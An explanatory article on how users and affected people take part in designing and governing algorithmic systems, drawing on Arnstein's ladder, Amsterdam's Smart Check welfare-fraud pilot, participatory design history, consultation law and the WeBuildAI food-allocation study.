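# User participation in developing and overseeing algorithmic systems

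## What it means for users to take part in an algorithmic system

An algorithmic system is software that ranks, scores, recommends, generates or decides, together with the people and rules around it. Employers use such systems to sort job applications, video sites to choose what plays next, and public agencies to pick which households to inspect. Engineers and managers usually decide how these systems work. User participation means letting people who work with the system or are affected by its results make some of those decisions, or share in making them.

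*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between instrumental and normative arguments for participation. The instrumental argument is that participation should lead to a better outcome, for instance because a caseworker knows which question on a form applicants always misread. The normative argument is that people ought to have a say in whatever governs them, even if the outcome stays the same. Evidence about outcomes can refute the instrumental argument but has little bearing on the normative one, so a project that appeals to both can claim success on whichever holds up.

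A city might score welfare applications, roughly as Amsterdam did in a trial. When a resident applies for benefits, a statistical model compares the application with past cases and gives it a score from 0 to 100. If the score is high, a caseworker investigates. The caseworker is an *operator*, a person who works with the system's output. The applicant is an *affected person*, and so is her child, who did not apply. Operators and affected people are both *users*. Most users never get a role in designing, auditing or correcting the system. A *participant* is a user, or someone standing in for users, to whom the city has given such a role.

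Operators and affected people often want different things. A caseworker may want fewer files and a clear reason for each score. An applicant wants the city to leave her alone unless it has good cause, and might prefer that no score existed. If the city asks only its caseworkers, it learns little about what applicants want.

### What users could decide, stage by stage

Developers take a system through roughly six stages, often returning to earlier ones, and at each stage someone makes a choice that a participant could make instead.

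During **problem formulation**, the city decides what the system is for. Participants could decide that it should identify people who receive less than they are legally entitled to, as well as people who receive too much. They could also decide that the city should not build it.

The **data** stage determines which past records the model uses and how they are labeled. At this stage, participants could decide that a late form does not count as fraud, even if investigators recorded it as fraud years ago.

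At the **model** stage, developers fit a rule to those records and choose how to trade one kind of error against another. Suppose the city receives 1,000 applications. If it investigates everyone who scores above 80, it opens 80 files and finds 35 wrongful claims. If it lowers the threshold to 60, it opens 200 files and finds 50. At the lower threshold, the city finds 15 more wrongful claims but needlessly investigates 105 more people, or seven for each extra wrongful claim it finds. Whether seven is too many is a question about fairness, and an applicant can answer it as well as an engineer can.

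During **evaluation**, the city tests the model before using it, and participants could name groups, such as single parents, whose error rates the city must compare. During **deployment**, the city decides how scores may be used, and participants could forbid caseworkers from withholding a payment during an investigation. **Monitoring** continues for as long as the system operates, and participants could set the error rate at which the city must switch it off.

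Early choices limit later ones. A panel that first meets at the evaluation stage can demand fewer errors for single parents, but the decision to look for fraud has already been made. In *Co-Producing AI*, Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) therefore propose joint decisions from the framing of the problem through to maintenance, with a community veto during the process. They based the proposal on a literature review and four workshops in Montréal with twenty researchers, industry practitioners and civil-society advocates, but nobody has yet tried it in full.

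### How much power: Arnstein's ladder

Users can be present at a stage without having power over it. The usual scale for measuring that power comes from American city planning. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) sorts participation into eight rungs according to how far citizens can determine the result. Arnstein drew on federal anti-poverty and urban renewal programmes, including Model Cities, which she had advised. The right-hand column applies her rungs to the welfare-scoring city.

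| Group | Rung | In the welfare-scoring city |
|---|---|---|
| Non-participation | 1. Manipulation | Officials seat residents on a board to win support for a finished system |
| | 2. Therapy | Officials answer complaints with classes on filling in forms |
| Tokenism | 3. Informing | The city publishes a leaflet about the score |
| | 4. Consultation | The city runs a survey or hearing and promises nothing |
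| | 5. Placation | A few residents advise, and officials judge whether the advice is feasible |
| Citizen power | 6. Partnership | The city and a residents' group share decisions under rules neither can change alone |
| | 7. Delegated power | Residents hold most of the seats, or a veto over launch |
| | 8. Citizen control | A residents' group runs the system |

The important division is between placation and partnership. In Philadelphia's Model Cities programme, residents rejected a weak advisory role and wrote a replacement into the city's grant application. They won five of eleven seats on the policy committee, more than $20,000 a month to hire their own organisers and planners, and the right to hold up any plan until the two sides had negotiated their differences. By Arnstein's count, only about fifteen of the first seventy-five Model Cities shared power to any significant degree, and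 all but one of those did so only after angry demands from citizens.

Arnstein's own examples show that people on a low rung can still have influence. In Denver, planners assumed that poor residents needed lessons in how to shop, since local storekeepers overcharged them. Residents replied that those storekeepers also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the planners dropped the lessons in favour of new credit institutions. This consultation changed the plan, but residents had no assurance that it would. Arnstein also conceded that neither citizens nor officials form a single bloc, that describing real programmes might take 150 rungs, and that the ladder leaves out the obstacles to reaching higher rungs, such as officials' racism and a community's difficulty in organising a group that represents it.

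Participants have *decision influence* when their input can change a decision about the system, including whether to build it. Ordinary user testing usually doesn't give them this influence. If the city times how quickly ten caseworkers find the score in a prototype, the designers learn something useful, but the caseworkers have no say in any decision. They would have influence if the city had promised beforehand to postpone the launch if more than two of them misread the score.

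Asking people to pick from a list can also hide what they would want if they knew of other options. Surveys in the 1960s repeatedly reported that poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds. Arnstein points out that most of the women did not know what else they could ask for, and that they might have ranked playgrounds lower if free health insurance had been an option. Some design scholars call it "pseudo-participation" when people can only choose among, or comment on, options that others have fixed.

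Delgado and colleagues reduce the ladder to four modes for AI projects: consulting people, including them in deliberation, collaborating with them on designs, and letting them own the process. They do not treat ownership as the right goal for every project. A caseworker might reasonably want a veto over how the score is used in her work but no role in maintaining the database.

### From trade unions to machine learning

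User participation in computing began with organised labour. In the early 1970s, computer professionals in Norway began working with the Iron and Metalworkers Union to give its members more influence over the new computers in their workplaces, as Kuhn and Winograd recount in *Participatory Design* (1996). Kristen Nygaard, a co-developer of the programming language SIMULA, helped union leaders secure a national agreement on the unions' right to take part in decisions about new technology. In Sweden, workers at a locomotive repair shop objected to how much time a computerised planning system allowed for each task. After studying the system with researchers from a project called DEMOS, they concluded that the real problem was the premise behind it, that only management should plan the work. The union ran its own investigation of production and used the results in bargaining.

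The best-known project, UTOPIA, started in 1981 with the Nordic graphic workers' unions. Its researchers built wooden mice and a cardboard laser printer so that newspaper workers could act out page layout on equipment that did not yet exist. In *Co-operative Design* (2000), Bødker, Ehn and colleagues, who had all taken part in the project, judged its methods a more important result than its software. They also observed that their earlier work had centred on negotiation, vetoes and law, but that by 2000 they had become "more of designers than of politicians".

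In Britain, the social scientist Enid Mumford came to participation partly by accident. Porra and Hirschheim (2007), in *A Lifetime of Theory and Action on the Ethical Use of Computers*, describe how she surveyed sales-office clerks at Turners Asbestos Cement, suggested that they think about how to solve the office's problems, and then forgot she had asked. The technical team later presented its own plan to the clerks, who were silent until a senior clerk stood up, thanked the team, and presented a work structure that the clerks had designed in the meantime. The company adopted their design. Mumford later developed a participative method called ETHICS (Effective Technical and Human Implementation of Computer-based Systems).

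Users can help design a system and still stop using it. In a later project, during the 1980s, sales staff at Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer manufacturer, helped design XSEL, a program that checked customers' orders for configuration errors. The sales offices welcomed it but gradually stopped using it. It added a step to their work, and salespeople could do a rough configuration in their heads faster than XSEL could get through its 15,000 rules.

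By the mid-1990s large software companies had adopted many participatory design techniques, but users did not always gain bargaining power as a result. Kuhn and Winograd cite four measures of user participation that Tom Erickson of Apple proposed in 1994: how directly users deal with designers, for how long, over how much of the system, and with how much control over decisions. The early Scandinavian projects scored high on all four, and labour agreements backed users' control over decisions. A company can score well on the first three measures while still making every decision itself.

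Machine learning made it harder to give users control, because developers no longer write out every rule for users to read and object to. They fit the rule to data, and many of the choices are in the labels, error weights and thresholds. Lee, Brubaker and colleagues (2018) called researchers together to work on this problem in *The Changing Contours of “Participation” in Data-driven, Algorithmic Ecosystems*. They kept the older requirement that people have meaningful influence over a system's direction, and identified new difficulties: people often cannot see the algorithm, and a community may disagree about whether to automate at all.

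### Where practice stands

Most projects described as participatory seem only to consult people. Delgado and colleagues examined 80 research papers that reported using participatory methods to design AI systems, and interviewed 12 of the researchers behind them. All 80 projects let participants shape the user interface. Only 8 involved them in setting the system's scope and purpose, and 8 let them comment on the model's type, inputs, objective or thresholds. No project let participants rule out AI, because the researchers had defined each one as an AI project from the start. Of the 68 projects that gathered people's preferences or values, 57 did so only once. One interviewee said, "When I say participatory, I mean two hours", and argued that this was still better than nothing.

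In 2023, Corbett and others placed recent participatory AI research on Arnstein's ladder and found that it mostly informed or consulted participants, according to *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025). *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) compared 56 guidance documents with a survey of 130 AI practitioners and interviews with ten. The guidance listed rebalancing decision power among the aims of involving people, but the practitioners' companies involved them chiefly for customer value and legal compliance. Most survey respondents came from Prolific, a platform for paid research participants, so the sample is at best a rough guide to the industry.

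A newer collection looks much more encouraging. In *Voices in the Loop*, Mushkani (2026) coded 131 documented projects, counting each project at every stage where users took part. Users took part in problem formulation in 85 projects, governance in 72, evaluation in 57, data collection in 37, deployment in 33, design in 24, model training in 16 and model development in 9. The largest group was community-led projects, with 39, followed by co-design with 26 and participatory governance with 22, while only 6 projects were participatory audits.

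In Mushkani's 2026 collection, 65 per cent of projects involved people in formulating the problem, while 10 per cent of those in Delgado's 2023 collection let people shape scope and purpose. Much of the gap comes from how the projects were selected. Mushkani included a project only if public documents showed a mechanism through which affected people or frontline staff could influence decisions, and excluded user testing without such influence. Many of Delgado's 80 research projects would probably not have met this requirement. Mushkani's collection also leans towards public, civic and humanitarian work, while Delgado's consists of papers from computing venues.

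So the 65 per cent covers only projects that had already met the threshold for inclusion, and does not measure how many projects meet it. Mushkani states that the collection is not a census. The searches ran mainly in English and German, and four countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Kenya) supply 71 of the 131 records. The governance figure needs particular caution because borderline cases could be included on the basis of documents such as a city's public register of algorithms. A documented channel for influence also does not prove that anyone used it to change something.

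Participants rarely contributed to the model itself in either collection. They helped develop the model in 7 per cent of projects in the 2026 collection and helped train it in 12 per cent, and they could comment on it in 10 per cent of projects in the 2023 collection. Because the two collections had very different inclusion criteria, these low figures probably aren't a result of how the projects were selected.

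Cost is one reason participation may not reach the model itself. Elmqvist and colleagues argue that no community process can realistically take part in training the largest general-purpose models, which can cost more than a billion dollars, and they focus instead on systems that developers build on top of those models. But a welfare score does not need that kind of budget, and a panel could debate its threshold, a single number, in an afternoon. The obstacle there is more likely a lack of explanation. One researcher told Delgado and colleagues that community members cannot discuss design choices until someone has shown them what each choice would do. Participation has reached the model where people have done that explaining. Elmqvist and colleagues point to a 2020 project by Nekoto and others on machine translation for more than 30 African languages, in which people without formal training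 helped to produce the datasets and benchmarks.

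## Deciding how much power participants have and who they are

Before a city or company invites people to help design an algorithmic system, it has to settle which decisions they can make. The organisers can start by listing which decisions are still open and stating whether participants can stop the project. If they can't, people who oppose the project need to know that before they agree to discuss its details.

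Someone should also be required to answer the participants' advice by a fixed date. In Leidschendam-Voorburg, a town next to The Hague, the ordinance for the welfare advisory council (Gemeente Leidschendam-Voorburg, *Verordening Participatieraad werk, inkomen, jeugd en zorg Leidschendam-Voorburg*) requires the town's executive to respond within ten weeks and to give written reasons if it departs from the advice. Amsterdam's equivalent (Gemeente Amsterdam, *Verordening op de Participatieraad Amsterdam*, 2015) required the executive to weigh the advice but not to reply to it. The only deadline was for the council, which had four weeks to advise and could extend that once. Neither council had a veto, but officials who must give written reasons can't quietly accept only the convenient parts of the advice.

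*Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) observes that AI governance frameworks call for documentation, impact assessments and monitoring, but seldom tie community input to changes in the system. It proposes a "participation ledger", a lasting record of what people contributed and what influence it had, which would carry over when a city changes suppliers. *Navigating Ethics and Power Dynamics through Participant-Designer Journey Mapping* (Tejo and Silva, 2024) offers a simpler aid, a chart on which designers and participants mark each point where they meet and where one side holds more power. Three design practitioners preferred the idea to nine alternatives, but they rated only a description of it. The chart also does not address managers who later overrule both the designers and the participants.

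### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reviews the application and can send it to investigators, who may demand bank records or visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to a city policy adviser's figures in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The newsroom Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw* reported the story jointly.

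In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would take over the first screening. The version it later tested used 15 facts about each applicant, including assets, past benefits and the number of addresses on file. Its developers trained it on 3,400 earlier investigations and chose a type of model that lets staff see how each fact affects the score. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of investigations. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

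In late 2021, city staff took the plan to the Participation Council, which advised the city on welfare policy. The council had up to 15 members, who were welfare recipients or representatives of their organisations. The staff explained the model's purpose, data and bias tests, and the members asked questions. The council remained unconvinced after two more meetings, and in March 2022 it advised the city to stop.

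The city's own account, Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024), lists the council's reasons. Members considered it discriminatory to treat a person's age as a sign of fraud. They thought the city was using too much personal data to find irregularities when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. They also objected that the city was running algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control.

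The city accepted part of this. Its developers used fewer variables and removed those that might introduce bias, such as age. But they kept building the model, and the council took no further part. Paul de Koning, who managed the later pilot, told the journalists that the full council was never going to support Smart Check. "There was too much emotion in that group", he said, and members feared another scandal like the national one in which an algorithm helped accuse tens of thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud. De Koning may be right that no version would have satisfied them. However, he joined the team after the council gave its advice, and the council's objections were specific enough for developers to act on some of them.

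The developers first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, in a trial that had no consequences for applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the technical companion to the investigation, reports that the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it.

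These comparisons depend on a definition of fairness that city officials chose because they wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. They calculated the percentage of people in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. For the original model, this was 13.7 per cent of Dutch applicants and 17.7 per cent of non-Dutch applicants. They could instead have calculated the percentage of flagged people in each group who were wrongly flagged, which was 39.6 per cent for Dutch applicants and 33.3 per cent for non-Dutch applicants. By that measure, Dutch applicants fared worse.

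To correct the bias, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Among people whose applications had deserved investigation, they gave less weight to those with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one. Among people whose applications had not deserved it, they did the reverse. Western and non-Western applicants then had nearly equal shares of wrongful flags, but the gap between parents and non-parents grew.

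In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model, and the bias reversed. The model now wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than other applicants. Lighthouse Reports could not fully explain the reversal. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people, so the model's threshold for flagging people was probably too low. Raising it would have reduced the number of investigations but might not have removed the new bias.

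The two accounts disagree about whether the pilot outperformed caseworkers. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the model "appeared to perform better than the old method" and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. According to the Pulitzer Center story, the model flagged more people than before and was no better than a caseworker at finding applications that deserved scrutiny. The journalists' account is more convincing because they obtained error counts for eight demographic groupings, while the city's account gives no figures. But the city calculated those counts and could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results. Lighthouse Reports adds that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so nobody could compare the two methods on the same applications.

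In November 2023 Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city, recommended ending the project. De Koning had wanted another 12 months of testing, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman in charge of social affairs, stopped the project later that month. The elected city council agreed in April 2024. By then the city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 on a review by the consulting firm Deloitte.

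The Participation Council therefore influenced which variables the model used but not whether the city built it. This is placation on Arnstein's ladder. The council told the city to stop. The city did so 20 months later, because of the pilot's results and the political risk of defending them. The council had warned of discrimination from the start, and a veto would have spared the city the pilot and much of the cost.

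Still, a veto would not have made welfare screening fair. The city's tests showed that its caseworkers also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, and ending the pilot returned the screening to them. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime council member, replied that the council had always called the existing process discriminatory. She and other advocates wanted the city to work on living costs, paperwork and its distrust of recipients. The city had instead asked the council about a model for finding incorrect applications, a problem its members would not have picked.

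The city abolished the council in January 2024. Gemeente Amsterdam's *intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024) cites an evaluation that found the system was not working properly, and the repeal does not mention Smart Check. A year later, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) set up a successor with six to twelve members and more administrative support. The executive must still weigh its advice, but the ordinance again sets no deadline for a reply and requires no written reasons.

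### Choosing the participants

Amsterdam reserved at least a third of the old council's seats for welfare recipients who represented only themselves. Organisations held the rest, at most one each. The city executive appointed the members, normally from the council's own nominations. This mix brought in people with time and experience, such as van der Vliet, who had helped found a group for women on welfare in the late 1970s. But most recipients had no vote on who represented them.

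Organisers can choose participants in several other ways, and each tends to leave out different people.

| Method | Who is likely to be absent | Cost | Why others might accept the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open call for volunteers | People with little spare time, or little trust in the organiser | Low | Anyone could have come |
| Elected representatives | People without a vote, such as job applicants in a staff election | Low if a union or council already exists | Voters can replace them |
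| Random selection | Small groups, and everyone who declines the invitation | High: invitations, pay, briefing, childcare | The organiser cannot hand-pick allies |
| Quotas | Groups that nobody thought to list | Moderate to high | The panel resembles the population on the listed traits |
| Paid online crowd | People who do not use the platform | Low per answer | Weak, since workers rarely learn what happened to their answers |

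Random selection can easily miss the people a system affects most. Amsterdam had about 35,000 welfare recipients at the end of 2024, roughly 4 per cent of its residents. If the city drew 15 residents at random, there would be about a 54 per cent chance (0.96¹⁵) that none of them received welfare. A random sample of 1,000 residents would include about 40 recipients, but a group that large is better suited to answering a survey than to questioning a data scientist.

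The city could instead draw names from all recent applications, including rejected ones, and reserve some seats for groups that past systems have treated badly. This would be better than drawing from its list of recipients, because Smart Check scored applicants and that list leaves out everyone whose application the city had turned down. Organisations could fill the remaining seats, because their staff can keep following a project after individual members have left.

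Welfare recipients may also worry that criticising the city will affect their benefits. To address this, Gemeente Amsterdam required the executive in 2015 to ensure that council members suffered no disadvantage as clients. It also capped their expense allowance based on national welfare law. A city that wants to pay members properly must first check that the payment won't reduce their benefits.

Developers of general-purpose AI models usually recruit participants themselves. *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Tseng and colleagues, 2024) reviews how they do it. Companies pay crowd-workers or contractors to compare pairs of model outputs, and most of the documentation reveals little about who these workers are. For one project, the AI company Anthropic asked 1,000 US adults, a sample representative by age, gender, income and geography, to propose and vote on principles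 for a model. OpenAI has recruited outside specialists to look for dangerous capabilities. Specialists may find faults that a random resident would miss, but they have no mandate to decide which faults the public should accept. The same limitation applies to the academic experts on the Algoritmeadviesraad, Rotterdam's municipal advisory council on algorithms.

Some people have a stake in a system without using it or receiving its decisions. Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025), in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, interviewed 12 such people, including data workers, activists and developers. They also cite Hollywood writers, who went on strike partly over AI, and Reddit moderators, who made more than 8,000 forums private to protest Reddit's data deals with AI firms. The writers and moderators got attention without being invited onto a panel because they could withhold something the companies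 needed, which a single welfare applicant can't do.

### Participation-washing

An organisation can hold workshops mainly so that it can say it consulted people. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, call this "participation-washing" and compare it with development projects that used manufactured consent as evidence of local support. They warn that when cities make workshops a condition of planning approval, the experts may hold them and ignore what people say.

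Sloane and colleagues count people who label images for pay as participants, along with people who unknowingly train a model when they solve a puzzle to log in to a website. They call this participation as *work*, and argue that companies should ask these people for consent, let them opt out, and pay them. They contrast it with participation as *consultation*, in which designers ask people for their views during a short project, and participation as *justice*, in which designers and participants build a long partnership that benefits both. They doubt that profit-driven companies can achieve participation as justice.

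*Power to the People?* (2022) defines participation more narrowly, counting people as participants only if they know they are participating. This definition is more useful for deciding who has power, because someone solving a login puzzle has no influence over the model. *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* (2024) warns that companies may mistake including people, or their data, for letting them participate.

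One reply is that consultation can improve a system even when it transfers no power. Amsterdam's developers dropped age from the model because the council objected to it, which would have benefited applicants if the model had stayed in use. A consultation also misleads people only if the organisers overstate how much power it gave participants, and Amsterdam's record on this is mixed. In its account, the city openly reports that the council wanted the project to end, but concludes that citizen participation played "a crucial role" in development, even though the city had rejected the council's main recommendation.

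It is hard to tell how common participation-washing is. Sloane and colleagues illustrate their argument with examples but do not try to count cases. Mushkani classed only 6 of 131 projects as public consultation and 3 as co-governance, but that collection excluded projects with no documented route to influence, where most participation-washing would be.

### Local participants and systems built for everyone

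A panel in Amsterdam can discuss how the city screens its own residents, but participation is much harder to organise for a model that hundreds of millions of people use for different purposes. Sloane and colleagues argue that cost discourages it. A company may consult people while it develops a product, but it then expects to sell the product in new places at little extra cost, and consulting people in each place would raise that cost.

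Suresh and colleagues argue that general-purpose models have a "participatory ceiling", a limit on how far affected communities can shape them. One reason is that companies own most of these models and have little incentive to share control, especially when they aren't liable for downstream harms. The other is that participants know most about their own circumstances, while a general-purpose model isn't built for any particular setting. A teacher can judge the risks of an AI tutor in her classroom, but her experience helps her much less if a company asks whether a model should value being respectful above conveying clear intentions.

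They propose moving participation to two levels above the general model. At the middle level, organisations in one field, such as medicine, would share data, audits and rules. At the top level, the people affected by a specific tool would decide whether they wanted it and on what terms. For example, patient groups could pool recordings of different dialects and use them to improve and test a shared speech-recognition model. A clinic's patients and staff could then decide whether to let software transcribe their appointments, without repeating all that testing.

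This proposal lets participants make decisions they have relevant knowledge about, and it gives them a realistic chance to refuse. But its case studies are hypothetical, and Suresh and colleagues concede that an adapted model inherits the biases of the model it is built on. The clinic can reject a transcription tool but can't make the developer change its training data. The researchers suggest that groups could bargain with developers collectively, for instance through a journalists' union that licenses its members' work.

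A more optimistic reply is that participation has stayed small because few people have funded anything larger. Elmqvist and colleagues cite work arguing that it needs investment in infrastructure comparable to what allowed commercial AI to scale. More money could pay for more panels, translators and local tests, but it would not settle what a company should do when panels in two countries want opposite things from the same model, or oblige the company to follow either of them.

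### Duties to consult before deployment

The law sometimes requires an organisation to consult people before it uses a system, as Article 47 of the Dutch Participation Act does. As Gemeente Amsterdam explains in the notes to its 2025 ordinance, municipalities must let welfare recipients or their representatives advise early on policy proposals, and must give them the support and information they need to do so. Amsterdam's ordinance lets its new council advise on projects, among other subjects, but the council can't block any of them.

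Works councils, which employees elect to represent them within a company, can have much more power. Under section 87 of Germany's Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the works council's agreement before it introduces technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If the two sides can't agree, the decision goes to a conciliation committee with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair. Since 2021, works councils that have to assess an AI system have also been able to bring in an expert without first proving that they need one. These rights come close to partnership on Arnstein's ladder, but only for employees of companies that have a works council. In a case like Smart Check, a works council could bargain over how the software monitors caseworkers, but it would not represent the people applying for welfare.

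The European Union's AI Act requires less. Under Article 26(7), employers must inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work, a category that includes many systems for hiring, allocating tasks and monitoring performance. The Act does not require employers to consult them, though stronger national rules still apply. Public bodies must also assess how certain high-risk systems could affect people's fundamental rights. The Act's preamble suggests involving representatives of affected groups in that assessment, but its articles do not require this. Both duties were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind, so the start date may have changed.

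In the United States, memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, covers federal agencies but not states or private companies. For "high-impact" AI, such as systems that help decide who receives a government benefit, agencies must follow minimum practices, including seeking feedback from end users and the public where appropriate. Agencies had a year to adopt the practices and had to stop using high-impact systems that did not comply, unless a senior official granted a waiver. The memorandum replaced one from 2024 that had specifically required agencies to consult affected communities, including underserved ones, about systems that affected people's rights. "End users" can mean the agency's own staff, so an agency might collect most of its feedback from caseworkers and very little from the people whose benefits they decide.

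## Turning participants' judgments into the system's rules

Participants may agree that a food charity should favour people in need, but its software can't apply that principle until someone decides how to measure need and how much extra driving is justified to reach people in greater need. A common way to decide is *preference elicitation*, in which researchers ask people questions, often choices between two cases, to learn what rule they would want applied. If researchers ask more than one person, they also need an *aggregation rule*, such as a vote count, to combine the judgments into one result.

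### Building a model of each participant

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, passes on surplus food. When a grocery shop has food that will soon expire, it calls the charity. One of the charity's dispatchers picks a food pantry, shelter or other organisation to receive the food, and a volunteer drives it there. On busy days each dispatcher handled more than 100 donations. Dispatchers often picked whichever recipient was convenient, and 20 per cent of the recipients ended up with 70 per cent of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm that would reduce the dispatchers' workload and spread the food more fairly. But donors are often in wealthier areas, so sending food to needier places could mean longer drives.

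In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) spent a year designing this algorithm with 23 participants. They were the three staff members who oversaw matching, people from eight recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple who took part together as one) and people from six donor organisations. Fifteen completed every individual session, and all but one of the participants were white. The researchers did not recruit the people who eat the food, because the charity had no contact details for them and the researchers thought these people knew too little about how deliveries worked. Staff at the recipient organisations stood in for them.

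The researchers first chose the features, the facts about each recipient that the algorithm could use. They took the factors that people had mentioned most often in earlier interviews and for which reliable data existed. These were travel time, the number of clients, the neighbourhood's income, poverty rate and access to fresh food, the time since the last donation, the number of recent donations, and the type of food. They left out each organisation's address and type because these might prompt prejudiced guesses about its clients. As a result, a participant who thought shelters should come before after-school programmes could not build that preference into the algorithm.

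Participants then made 40 to 50 *pairwise comparisons* in an hour while thinking aloud. Each comparison described two imaginary recipients, and the participant chose which should get the donation. One recipient might be ten minutes away in a neighbourhood with 15 per cent poverty, and the other 40 minutes away in a neighbourhood with 45 per cent.

From these answers the researchers fitted a *random utility model* for each person. It assumes that people attach a value, or utility, to each option, and that this value varies a little each time they judge it. The typical utility of a recipient *x* is a weighted sum of its features:

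u(x) = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ

Fitting the model means finding the weights, β, that best predict the participant's choices. Suppose every feature runs from 0 to 1, and a volunteer's answers imply a weight of 3 for poverty and −2 for travel time. Recipient X has a poverty value of 0.8 and a travel value of 0.5, so its utility is 2.4 − 1.0 = 1.4. Recipient Y has values of 0.4 and 0.1, so its utility is 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0. The model therefore predicts that the volunteer will choose X more often than Y. If each utility varies independently around its typical value with a standard deviation of 1, the chance of choosing X is Φ(0.4/√2), or about 61 per cent, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

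In another session, participants wrote their own rules by giving points to each feature. This helped some of them notice inconsistencies. One volunteer had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, and decided while writing her rules that size should not matter. Thirteen participants then made another 50 to 100 comparisons to retrain their fitted models.

Finally, the researchers checked both models with the person they were meant to represent. They tested the models on 50 new comparisons and, without revealing which model was which, went through every case in which the two disagreed with each other or with the participant. Ten of the 15 participants chose the fitted model and five chose their written rules. Among the 14 people with complete results, the fitted models predicted 83 per cent of the new answers on average and the written rules 78 per cent, compared with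 50 per cent for guessing. The fitted models were much less accurate for some participants. For one volunteer, the fitted model was right only 56 per cent of the time, while her own rules were right 80 per cent.

### Letting the models vote

When a donation came in, each participant's model would rank all possible recipients. Lee and colleagues combined these rankings with the *Borda count*. If there are *m* options, the first option on a ranking earns *m* − 1 points, the second earns *m* − 2, and so on down to zero for the last. The option with the most points across all the rankings comes first.

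Here is a small example with three models and four recipients.

| Ranking | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model: A > B > C > D | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Second model: B > C > A > D | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Third model: A > C > B > D | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Total with equal weights | **7** | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Total with the second model counted twice | 8 | **9** | 7 | 0 |

With equal weights, A beats B by 7 points to 6. If the organisers count the second model twice, B wins by 9 to 8, even though all three rankings are unchanged. Whoever sets the weights can therefore decide who gets the food without changing anyone's stated views. Whoever draws up the list of options has similar power. If C drops out while the second model still counts twice, A and B tie with 6 points each, although each model still ranks A and B in the same order.

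Lee and colleagues set each group's share of the votes in the charity's algorithm by asking participants how much say each group should have and averaging the answers. Staff received 46 per cent, recipient organisations 24, volunteers 19 and donors 11. The researchers then divided each group's votes evenly among its members, so each of the three staff models had about 15 votes out of 100 and each of the eight recipient models had three. If every model had counted equally, staff would have had 13 per cent of the votes.

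Staff models put much more weight on travel time and on how long a recipient had gone without a donation, while the other groups weighted most factors roughly equally. Giving staff a larger share therefore made poverty and food access count for less in the algorithm's decisions.

Still, the participants chose these weights themselves. Thirteen of 15 gave staff the largest share, because staff ran the operation and knew the most about it, and even the donors gave donors little say. Letting participants choose is better than having a developer set the weights alone. But the charity's clients had no part in the choice, and they might have wanted more votes for the organisations that feed them. The researchers also picked the Borda count before asking participants what they thought of it. Most liked it, but three had trouble thinking of an alternative.

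People can also try to game a vote. A pantry in a very poor neighbourhood could exaggerate how much it cares about poverty, since a higher weight on poverty would bring it more food. Lee and colleagues consider this unlikely to work, because each model is one of many and affects a long series of unpredictable decisions. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could steer a particular donation, but it is less convincing for a pantry that would gain a little from every donation. The researchers accept that the question needs testing in real use.

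### What participation changed at the charity

All the participants told Lee and colleagues in interviews that the charity's concern for fairness and its openness to different groups made the algorithm and the charity seem fairer and more trustworthy. Eight became more sympathetic towards the charity, some because they had found the choices so hard to make. One volunteer thought the algorithm was fair because many people had built it, but she trusted the charity less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty and food access.

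The staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but the volunteers' models varied, and some gave the recipients' needs equal weight. Staff members also discovered that they disagreed about whether larger or mid-sized organisations should come first.

These interviews show how people felt after spending hours building an algorithm with the researchers. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether a driver or pantry manager who didn't take part would also find the algorithm fairer.

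The researchers ran the algorithm on 1,760 past donations from March to August 2018 to find out who would receive food. They compared its choices with the dispatchers' actual choices and with a random draw from the recipients that were open and could take the food.

| | Dispatchers | Participants' algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality of donations (Gini index, 0 = equal, 100 = one recipient gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
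| Share of donations going to the half of recipients that got least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate where the food went | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median household income where the food went | $42,255 | $40,275 |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

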